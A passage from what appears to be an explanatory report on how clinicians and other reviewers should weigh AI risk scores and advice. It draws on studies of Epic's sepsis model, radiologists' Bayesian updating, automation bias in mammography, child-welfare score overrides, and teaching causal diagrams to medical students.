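Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but a larger share of MetroHealth's alerts were true because specificity was 96% there, compared with 83% at Michigan. The ward calculation above is right only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and in practice they often change with the patients.

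Age groups within one health system show the same thing. In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays without retraining it. Sepsis occurred in 7.0% of patients over 69 and 0.7% of those under 34. If the model had the same sensitivity and specificity in the younger group as in the older one, about 1.4% of the younger group's alerts would be true. The actual figure was 22.9%, higher than the 13.7% for older patients, because young patients without sepsis hardly ever reached the threshold. The model also missed 65% of the young patients who had sepsis.

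The good headline results for version 2 need qualification. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and so left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

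Researchers also usually judge the model on each patient's highest score, while staff see a stream of scores. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 by the usual method and 0.62 when they judged individual predictions by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. False alerts per true alert rose from 6 to 24. The usual method makes the model look more accurate partly because it takes the highest score from the last eight hours before sepsis and ignores earlier false alarms in the same patient.

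Epic told Wong and colleagues in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2, while more than 100 still used version 1.

### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

AUC measures only ranking, not whether a stated risk of 20% is right. The table shows an invented model that ranks 1,000 patients sensibly but is badly calibrated.

| Stated risk | Patients | Sepsis cases expected | Sepsis cases observed | Observed risk |
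|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 6 | 1% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 15 | 5% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 20 | 20% |

Patients with higher stated risks developed sepsis more often, so the model would help a nurse decide whom to see first. But it predicted 150 cases and there were 41. A doctor who gave strong antibiotics to everyone above 50% would treat 100 patients, 80 of them unnecessarily. The hospital could correct the probabilities by replacing each stated risk with the rate of sepsis observed among patients given that risk. The AUC would stay the same, because the order of the patients would not change.

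A model's score can overstate risk when the model comes from a place where the condition is more common, or when the score was never meant to be a probability. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) retrained version 2 of the model on local patients and ran it silently on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts. It ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.89, but they warn that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even at the highest thresholds, no more than 50% of alerts were true.

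They also found an average gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk when they treated the score as a percentage. That gap is large given that only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. A model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have almost no average gap, but it would be useless for deciding whom to examine. A reviewer therefore needs to know both how well a model ranks patients by risk and how well it is calibrated.

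The figures also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions and found sepsis in 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2% of encounters. Under the definition used to train the model, 11.4% of alerts were correct, compared with 5.9% and 6.8% under the other two.

### What a threshold assumes about harm

A doctor should act on a risk when the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Let *p* be the probability of sepsis, *B* the benefit of acting if the patient has it, and *H* the harm of acting if she doesn't. Acting is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as:

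*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Suppose a hospital judges the benefit of catching a case early to be 19 times the harm of an unnecessary bedside check. The risk threshold for a check is then 1/20, or 5%. Strong antibiotics can do more harm, so the benefit might be only four times the harm, raising the threshold to 1/5, or 20%. A patient with a 12% risk should get the check but not, on that figure alone, the antibiotics.

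In the 2021 results, patients with an alert had an average risk of 12%, and patients without one had 5.4%. If the threshold for acting is 5%, staff should act on both groups, and if it is 20%, they should act on neither. Unless a doctor had other information, the alert could change her decision only if her threshold lay between 5.4% and 12%. Dutta and colleagues did a fuller analysis of this kind and found version 2 useful only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

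The choice of threshold therefore depends on who will respond and what they will do. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic replied to the 2021 study by saying a low threshold suited a rapid response team and a higher one suited attending physicians and nurses. That is reasonable, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it was already missing.

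A hospital also has to convert the probability into a score. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the cutoff score that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37. With those cutoffs, a score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Frequent alerts add to the harm because each one can leave clinicians with less attention for the next. Hospitals often mute further alerts for a few hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms had silenced alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

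### What a single percentage conceals

Of two patients with identical records, one may develop sepsis and the other may not. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the outcome given what the hospital has measured. A stated risk of 12% makes this uncertainty explicit. Training on more patients would not remove it, but a better blood test might.

The 12% estimate could come from 840 sepsis cases among 7,000 similar patients or from 3 among 25, and the percentage alone does not show which. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 13% for the large group and from about 4% to 30% for the small one. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the true risk epistemic uncertainty, and it shrinks as researchers collect more relevant data. For a doctor whose treatment threshold is 20%, the small group does not settle whether to treat, because its interval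 includes risks on both sides of the threshold.

Unfamiliar patients are a harder problem because even a model with a great deal of data may have little on patients like them. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The children's model caught 36% of sepsis cases overall but only 22% among Black children, according to TechTarget. The entire study had 189 cases, so the figure for any subgroup is uncertain.

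Poor performance can have causes other than scarce data. Dutta and colleagues found that version 2's AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They suggest that intensive care patients are harder to rank because nearly all of them are at high risk and have abnormal test results. If so, training on more intensive care patients would help less than finding a measurement that tells them apart.

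Patients and practices also change over time. Dutta and colleagues saw no decline in version 2 over less than six months, but no clinician was seeing its scores. Live alerts may change the data. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert could lead doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. More flagged patients would then count as septic, and the model would appear more accurate. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely.

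### Probabilities, intervals, sets and stated confidence

A single probability is the easiest form of uncertainty for a reviewer to use, because she can compare it directly with a threshold. Its reliability depends on where it is used, so the hospital has to check how many of its own patients with a given score had the condition. The 2026 studies show that this check is necessary for version 2.

There is less evidence that showing such scores improves decisions. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study linking Epic's sepsis model to better outcomes. In that study, the odds of sepsis-related death in hospital fell by 44% after alerts began. But the researchers had identified sepsis from billing codes, and greater awareness may have led doctors to record milder cases as sepsis.

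Results for other tools look more encouraging. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* describes an 11-hospital rollout of a different Epic score, which automatically alerts rapid response teams. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the teams attended more of these patients. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports a claim by Johns Hopkins University that its sepsis system reduced deaths by nearly 20%. Neither result shows that clinicians reasoned better about a displayed probability. Deaths at RWJBarnabas may have fallen because a team came to the bedside, and other changes in care could have contributed.

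An interval, such as "12%, with a range of 4% to 30%", shows some of the uncertainty that a single figure hides. It is most useful when it crosses a threshold, because the reviewer then knows that better information could change her decision. But intervals usually cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of patients, on the assumption that new patients resemble the old ones. Wong and colleagues gave version 2's AUC an interval of 0.81 to 0.83 at Michigan and 0.92 to 0.93 at MetroHealth. Both intervals were narrow because the samples were large, but neither indicated how well the model would perform at the other hospital. These intervals describe the model's overall performance, but an interval around one patient's risk can mislead in the same way.

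A set of possible diagnoses suits cases with more than two answers. One method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. The developers take past cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. They record the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each case.
3. They find the cut-off that 90% of those probabilities reach.
4. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose probability reaches the cut-off.

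About 90% of such lists will contain the correct diagnosis if new patients resemble the past cases. A list with one entry suggests an easy case, and a long list suggests a hard one. However, the 90% is an average. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of 900 typical patients and 45% of 100 unusual ones, they contain it for 900 of the 1,000. The guarantee then holds, even though the lists miss the correct diagnosis for 55 of the 100 unusual patients. A list also doesn't show which diagnosis would be the most dangerous to miss.

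The sepsis studies did not show clinicians intervals or sets, so they did not test whether either would improve decisions. An interval might prompt a useful test, or it might lead a busy doctor to ignore the number.

Reviewers need to be most cautious about a language model's stated confidence. A chatbot that says it is "90% confident" in a diagnosis has usually generated that phrase the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that such answers are right 90% of the time. A hospital can test this by collecting answers with that label and counting how many were correct. If 150 out of 200 were, a reviewer should read "90%" as 75%, at least for similar questions. The number will help her decide which answers to override only if it is also lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

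Asking a language model the same question several times is another way to gauge its confidence. Varying answers are a useful warning, but consistent ones may all contain the same mistake. The car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment made a similar error when they trusted two matching verdicts from one model. The wrong explanations in the research Columbia described also suggest that a high confidence score could do harm by making a wrong answer more persuasive, although that research did not test stated confidence separately.

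### Uncertainty questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who sees a risk score, an alert or a confidence figure can ask:

- What event does the number refer to, and over what period? Sepsis in the next four hours is much less likely than sepsis at any time in the stay.
- Is it a probability or only a score? If it is a score, how many patients here with the same score had the condition?
- How common is the condition among patients like this one, and how much does the alert change that risk?
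- Who chose the threshold, and for what action? A threshold for a bedside check may be far too low for a drug.
- How many patients like this one did the developers have data on, and have the patients, treatments or definitions changed since?
- If there is a range or a list, does it allow for differences between hospitals, or only for the limited size of one sample?
- Does the score already include the signs that worry her? If it does, she should not count them again when she combines the score with her own judgement.

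She can answer the last question herself if she knows the model's inputs. She can answer most of the others only if someone at her hospital has compared past scores with outcomes, ideally before the alert went live. If nobody has, she can still use a high score as a reason to look at the patient, but she should not read it as a percentage or treat a low score as evidence that the patient is safe.

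## How radiologists and child-welfare screeners weighed machine advice

A reviewer who already has a view of a case must decide how much a machine's advice should change it. That depends on how good the advice is and on how much of the evidence behind it she has already used. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues measured how well radiologists make this judgement. The National Bureau of Economic Research circulated the first version in 2023.

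### An AI more accurate than most of its users

The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists examined past cases from 324 Stanford patients. Depending on the experimental condition, they saw the chest X-ray by itself, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each possible finding from the image alone. The radiologists gave their own probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

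Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. If the AI detected something real that the panel missed, that counted as an error.

To see how AI advice changed a radiologist's judgment, the researchers needed the same person to read the same X-ray with and without the advice. In one group, 33 radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient only once.

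The main results cover two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest. The AI's AUC was 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction reached an AUC of 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

Even so, showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, but showing them the clinical history reduced the average gap between their probability estimates and the panel's verdict by 4%.

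The radiologists did take the AI's advice into account, moving their probabilities about 18% closer to its predictions. The advice helped in some cases and hurt in others, and the effects cancelled out. It helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It hurt when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that a finding was absent. The harm needs explaining, because someone who used extra information correctly would not expect to do worse with it.

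### Bayes' rule and overlapping evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in patients with the condition than in patients without it. In an invented example, an AI flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 10% of those who do not, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of pneumonia starts with odds of 30/70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives odds of 2.57, or a probability of 72%.

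That answer is right only if the flag is independent of the evidence behind her 30%, both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. Suppose she reached 30% because of a shadow on the X-ray, and the AI reacted to the same shadow. She then needs to know how often the AI flags patients who have such a shadow. If it flags 90% of those with pneumonia and 60% of those without, the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, and her odds rise from 0.43 to 0.64, a probability of 39%. The AI is as accurate as before, but her 30% already reflected most of the information in the flag.

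Overlap can even change whether the doctor should raise or lower her estimate. Suppose that 10% of all patients have pneumonia and that a well-calibrated AI gives this patient a 30% risk. Taken alone, that score is evidence of pneumonia, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the AI may usually give much higher scores when a shadow like this one really is pneumonia. If, among patients with such a shadow, 20% of those with pneumonia and 40% of those without it get a score near 30%, the likelihood ratio is 0.5. The doctor should then lower her own estimate from 30% to 18%. If she treats the AI's score as independent evidence, she will raise it to 62%.

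### Too little weight, and sometimes the wrong direction

Agarwal and colleagues used a version of this rule to estimate how radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds before seeing it)

A radiologist who updates correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for what she has already seen. The researchers estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight relative to their own reading. The model that fitted best was also one in which they wrongly treated the AI's prediction as independent of that reading.

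In the first pneumonia example, the errors nearly cancel. A weight of 0.26 reduces a likelihood ratio of 6 to about 1.6, so a doctor who gives her own view full weight raises her estimate from 30% to 41%, close to the correct 39%. In the second example, she raises it to 38% when she should lower it to 18%, because underweighting only makes the change smaller and doesn't reverse its direction.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that someone who only underweights advice still benefits from seeing it. Ignoring the overlap, however, can leave her worse off. The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although correct updating would have lowered them. In 22.5% of the classified assessments, ignoring the overlap pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and in those cases the AI's predictions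 made her less accurate.

These radiologists had some training before they started. They learned how the developers had built the AI, that it used only the X-ray, and how it had performed against other radiologists. They saw its output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. Some could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference.

The experiment cannot show whether the radiologists reasoned badly about the AI or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how it worked. If they reasoned badly, they would need practice in combining evidence. If they misunderstood the AI, they would need better information about it.

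Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI advice. That is a strong conclusion from one older image classifier, judged on one finding at a time. The harm is better established, since it appeared in a direct comparison of readings with and without the AI and persisted when the researchers changed how they defined the correct answer.

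### How much the overlap explains

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a theoretical paper by Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), works out when advice should hurt a person who ignores overlap, the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. Her gain from the advice is the value of the remaining information minus the loss from using it badly.

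If the AI's evidence overlaps little with the reviewer's, she benefits even from a fairly weak AI. If the overlap is intermediate, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a good enough one helps. If the overlap is high, she never does better with the advice than the better of the two would do alone. An AI that uses evidence the reviewer lacks may therefore be more useful than a more accurate one that relies on what she can already see. These results come from a mathematical model, which does not measure how much overlap a given hospital's system has.

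An experiment on guessing ages raises doubts about the formula that Agarwal and colleagues fitted. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 US residents photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Participants then received an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their answer.

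Participants changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident view, less when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a confident view. With a fixed likelihood ratio, Bayes' rule instead produces the biggest changes when people start out unsure. For example, a ratio of 6 raises a 30% estimate by 42 percentage points but a 5% estimate by only 19. Two other models of belief change predicted participants' answers better than the one fitted to the radiologists. The pattern was the same whether or not participants had learned how accurate the AI was.

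These were lay people who received a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw probabilities, so the result may not carry over. But it suggests that the weight of 0.26 may be an average of large reactions to some predictions and none to others. If radiologists also react most strongly when the AI contradicts them, that would help explain why it hurt their performance when they had been confident that a finding was absent.

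### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In a German-led experiment, radiologists followed advice far too readily. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

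| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups performed about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists graded correctly more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of the grades wrong.

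Simulating the AI let the researchers control which suggestions were wrong, but it makes the size of the effect hard to apply elsewhere. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, and their errors may have been easier or harder to spot than a real system's. The 10 correct suggestions at the start may also have given readers good reason to trust what followed. A wrong grade doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart. In a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing.

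Other experiments had similar results. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. AI advice can therefore affect what evidence reviewers gather as well as how they weigh it, and teaching them Bayes' rule would not help them assess a lesion they had not looked at.

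### What experience protects against

The mammography results compare performance with right and wrong suggestions, but they do not show how well each group would have done unaided. So the very experienced radiologists may have resisted bad advice better, or they may have been better at grading those images anyway.

A Swedish study helps separate the two explanations. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025), 259 primary care doctors and medical students made unaided diagnoses from 21 photographs of children's eardrums, then saw all the photographs again with made-up AI probabilities. These favoured the wrong diagnosis on three images, and the table gives accuracy on those three.

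| Clinical experience | Unaided | With wrong advice | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| 5 years or less | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

With wrong advice, the most experienced doctors lost about as many percentage points of accuracy as the students did. They still did better than the students, largely because they had started higher. As a share of their starting accuracy, they lost less, about a third compared with the students' half. Neither comparison is precise, because there were only three misleading images and 34 doctors in the most experienced group.

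*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, a preprint by Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), found a much larger difference. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, trainees made no correct decisions, while clinicians who had completed their training were right two-thirds of the time. But the 21 clinicians in the analysis made only two decisions each with the AI's help, and its suggestion was wrong in only some of them.

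Experience therefore seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it. Much of the protection comes from being able to make the diagnosis unaided.

### Why one study found too little weight and another too much

Agarwal and colleagues compared how much radiologists changed their assessments in response to the AI with how much they should have changed them, across all the AI's predictions. Dratsch and colleagues looked at what happened when the advice was wrong. A radiologist can both adjust by the wrong amount and be misled by wrong advice on the same image.

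Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 45% chance that a finding is serious and will act if the chance exceeds 50%. The AI flags the finding, which provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. She should raise her estimate to 83%. If she gives the flag a weight of 0.26, she raises it only to 57%, which is still enough to change her decision. If the finding turns out to be harmless, the mammography study's measure would record that she followed wrong advice, even though she gave that advice too little weight.

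Low accuracy when an AI's advice is wrong is weak evidence that a reviewer trusts the AI too much. A reviewer who gives a good AI exactly the right weight will still follow some of its mistakes, because she cannot always tell which advice is wrong. Researchers also need to know what the same reviewer does when the advice is right.

In the Swedish data, when participants were right at first and the AI's advice was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). When they were wrong at first and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). The same group therefore relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Telling them to trust it less would probably have reduced the first error and increased the second.

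The mammography readers saw a single suggested grade, which is easy to accept unchanged, while the chest radiologists saw a probability. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that showing probabilities could reduce over-reliance, as could teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing probabilities is a reasonable suggestion, but the chest radiologists still combined them badly with their own estimates.

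### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how experts handled wrong scores in real work. Call workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that summarises a family's records as a risk score from 1 to 20. The score combines predictions of whether authorities will remove a child from home and whether someone will report the child again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate.

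The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so the tool had calculated some scores from incorrect data. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

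The workers had information that was not reflected in the faulty score, because they knew what the caller had reported and could open the records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the study that they could see the correct child-welfare history even when the tool had miscalculated it. A worker who saw several earlier reports on a family with a surprisingly low score had good reason to doubt the score, even if she did not know what had gone wrong.

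This evidence is encouraging, but it does not establish that the workers protected more children. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have shown, which are themselves only predictions. Some facts in a file, such as who the suspected abuser is, also change as a case develops, so a recalculated score may differ from the displayed one for reasons unrelated to the fault. Most of the errors in the displayed scores were small.

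The errors were also not randomly assigned. A count could wrongly show zero only for a family with something on record, and workers may have been inclined to investigate such families whatever the score. The study also does not show whether workers would notice a flaw in the model itself. They can find a report missing from the count by checking the file, but a model that gives too much weight to poverty, for example, could produce a plausible score from correct facts.

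### Overrides in courts and hospitals

Overrides in court have a less encouraging record. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies of risk tools that help judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. The tools reduced detention less than supporters had hoped, or not at all, partly because some judges followed them far more often than others. In one study, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

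Another study examined Maryland sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to accept mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Someone who saw only the harsh errors would have overestimated how well judges caught mistakes.

Overriding can also become less common with time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

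Fewer rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking. Their monthly workload nearly doubled over the period, which makes the second explanation plausible, but patient mortality did not change. To tell which is right, a hospital would need to know whether radiologists were still rejecting the AI's false alarms.

### Knowing what the model does not know

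The call workers could correct a score because they knew something that had not gone into it. A reviewer can look for such knowledge by listing the reasons for her own view and checking which of them the model has not used.

Suppose a call worker is worried because a family's file shows three earlier reports. If the score is low because the tool counted none of them, she should give them full weight as new evidence. But they are no reason to raise her estimate further if the score is high because the tool already counted all three. A fresh injury the caller has just described is new evidence either way, because the tool uses only the county's records.

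A radiologist also needs to consider what the AI may have found that she missed. If she rejects every prediction she cannot confirm by eye, she loses the benefit of an AI trained on far more images than she will ever read. The AI's lack of clinical history is a good reason to override it when the history points clearly to another diagnosis, but not when the history is unremarkable.

A radiologist probably benefits from knowing how reliable her own judgement is. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from the 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Among radiologists of similar unaided accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Each standard deviation of improvement in this match was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, compared with an average gain of 0.52. The association was not statistically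 significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, and it does not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI.

Knowing which inputs a model lacks is not enough either. The radiologists had learned that the AI used only the X-ray, yet they gained no more from its predictions with the clinical history than without it. They could tell from the list of inputs that the AI had seen the same image, but not how often it would agree with them about a shadow that turned out to be harmless. A hospital could measure this by having radiologists record their readings before they see the AI's output, then checking how often the AI flagged the same findings in patients with the disease and in patients without it.

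## Medical students taught to draw causal diagrams

Knowing that a model lacks some information helps a reviewer only if she can work out how the gap might distort the model's advice. Leeds Medical School in England teaches its third-year students a formal version of this reasoning. They learn to draw causal diagrams while planning an imaginary study of why some patients receive the care a clinical guideline recommends and others do not. After a lecture on causal inference, they fill in a two-sided worksheet and discuss it in small groups later the same day.

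### From a research question to a diagram

Suppose a student picks a guideline under which patients with suspected sepsis should get antibiotics within an hour. The worksheet sets her four tasks:

1. Choose an outcome and an exposure. The outcome is whether each patient received the recommended care, here antibiotics within the hour. The exposure is the possible cause she wants to study, and it has to be something the health service could change, such as whether a specialist sepsis nurse saw the patient.
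2. List other variables that are likely to affect the outcome.
3. Sort those variables into three groups. A confounder influences both the exposure and the outcome. A mediator lies between them, because the exposure changes it and it changes the outcome. A competing exposure affects the outcome but has no causal link with the exposure.
4. Draw the diagram.

The day of the week would be a confounder if the nurse works mostly on weekdays, when more doctors are on duty. How quickly a doctor reviews the patient would be a mediator if the nurse's job is to call the doctor. The ward's stock of antibiotics might be a competing exposure.

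Students are told to rely on timing, because a cause must come before its effect. A variable fixed before the exposure can be a confounder but not a mediator. Under the strict form of this rule, students assume that every earlier variable affects every later one unless there is definitive evidence that it does not.

An analyst draws the diagram to find the adjustment set, the variables she should hold constant when she estimates the effect of the exposure. She should adjust for the day of the week by comparing weekday patients with each other and weekend patients with each other. The speed of the doctor's review does not belong in the set, even though it strongly predicts the outcome.

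For example, suppose a doctor comes quickly to 80% of the patients the nurse sees and to 40% of similar patients she does not see. Patients get antibiotics on time in 90% of cases when the doctor comes quickly and in 40% when the doctor is slow. Overall, 80% of the nurse's patients get antibiotics on time, compared with 60% of the others, so she raises the rate by 20 percentage points. But if an analyst compared the two groups only among patients the doctor reached quickly, the rate would be 90% in both, and among patients the doctor reached slowly, it would be 40% in both. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the nurse made no difference, because these comparisons hold constant how quickly the doctor comes, which is what the nurse changes.

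### How the students did

A researcher marked the worksheets of 85 students. Nearly all finished the first two tasks, listing a median of eight variables. Fewer finished the sorting (71, or 83.5%) or the drawing (66, or 77.6%), and 58 finished both.

Of the 71 students who sorted their variables, 84.5% put at least one in the wrong group. The errors depended heavily on which label the student used.

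| Label the student chose | Variables given that label | Share labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 252 | 4.4% |
| Mediator | 123 | 56.9% |
| Competing exposure | 137 | 67.9% |

The low error rate for confounders means that when students called something a confounder, they were usually right. It does not show that they could find the confounders on their lists. Under the strict timing rule, most causes of the outcome that precede the exposure count as potential confounders, so a student could make few errors by using that label for everything. Eleven students made no errors, and nine of them had used no other label.

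The rule may also have made some reasonable answers count as mistakes. A student could defend calling the ward's antibiotic stock a competing exposure, but someone applying the rule strictly might call it a confounder because it was there before the nurse arrived.

Drawing the diagram made students reconsider their variables, but often did not improve their answers. Among the 66 students who drew one, 92.4% misclassified at least one variable. Of the 58 who did both tasks, ten sorted every variable correctly on paper and only four did so in their drawings, so the errors were not simply due to weaker students reaching the last task. Many had changed their lists between the tasks, and the total number of variables rose from 425 to 458, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

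Almost every diagram was also missing arrows. Nine students left out the arrow from the exposure to the outcome, the relationship they were supposed to be studying. Leaving out an arrow means claiming that one thing has no effect on another. But only one student drew a loop in which a variable caused itself, and few of the other errors suggested that students had misunderstood the basic idea.

Not every wrong label would bias an analysis. A student who mistakes a confounder for a competing exposure may still adjust for it and avoid bias, but one who mistakes it for a mediator will leave it out and get a biased estimate. By this more lenient standard, 24 of the 71 written classifications (33.8%) and 16 of the 66 diagrams (24.2%) would have led to an unbiased estimate.

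### What the exercise leaves open

Nobody tested the students before the lecture, and the study had no comparison group, so the results cannot show how much they learned. They may have done much worse beforehand. They also had little time, and the researcher suspected that some felt obliged to put something in every group to show they knew the difference between the groups. Only one person judged the answers, although experienced analysts can disagree on such questions.

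The students were also planning their own analysis rather than looking for the flaw in someone else's, and no AI recommendation was involved. A student might have confused mediators with competing exposures but still seen why the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low risk, or drawn a perfect diagram but still accepted a bad recommendation on a busy ward. No published study appears to have taught people causal reasoning and then tested them on AI recommendations, so the case for teaching it to reviewers rests on indirect evidence.

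### What a reviewer needs and what an analyst needs

A hypothetical AI advises social workers on which families to send on a parenting programme. It strongly recommends the programme because, in its data, only 10% of families who took part were reported to the authorities again within a year, compared with 25% of families who did not.

A social worker who knows how referrals to the programme work can recognise confounding by asking who took part. If caseworkers offered places mainly to families who were already coping well, those families would have had fewer new reports even without the programme.

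She can also ask who is missing from the data. Suppose 200 families started the programme, 100 finished, and the AI's data include only those who finished. Ten of the finishers were reported again, but so were 40 of the 100 who dropped out. That makes 50 of the 200, or 25%, the same rate as for families who never started. The programme appeared to help only because the data left out the families who dropped out. This is selection bias, a distortion caused by how people enter or leave the data.

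The social worker can raise either problem without a formula, and she can usually tell which way it biases the result. Here both problems make the programme look better than it is, so she has reason to give the recommendation less weight or to ask for figures on everyone who started it.

Correcting the estimate is harder. An analyst should probably adjust for the number of earlier reports on a family, which affects both the offer of a place and the chance of another report. She should leave out parents' stress at the end of the programme, since the programme may work by reducing it. Household income could be a confounder if it was recorded before the referral, but a mediator if it was recorded a year later. The Leeds students found these decisions very difficult, and a mistake can introduce a new bias.

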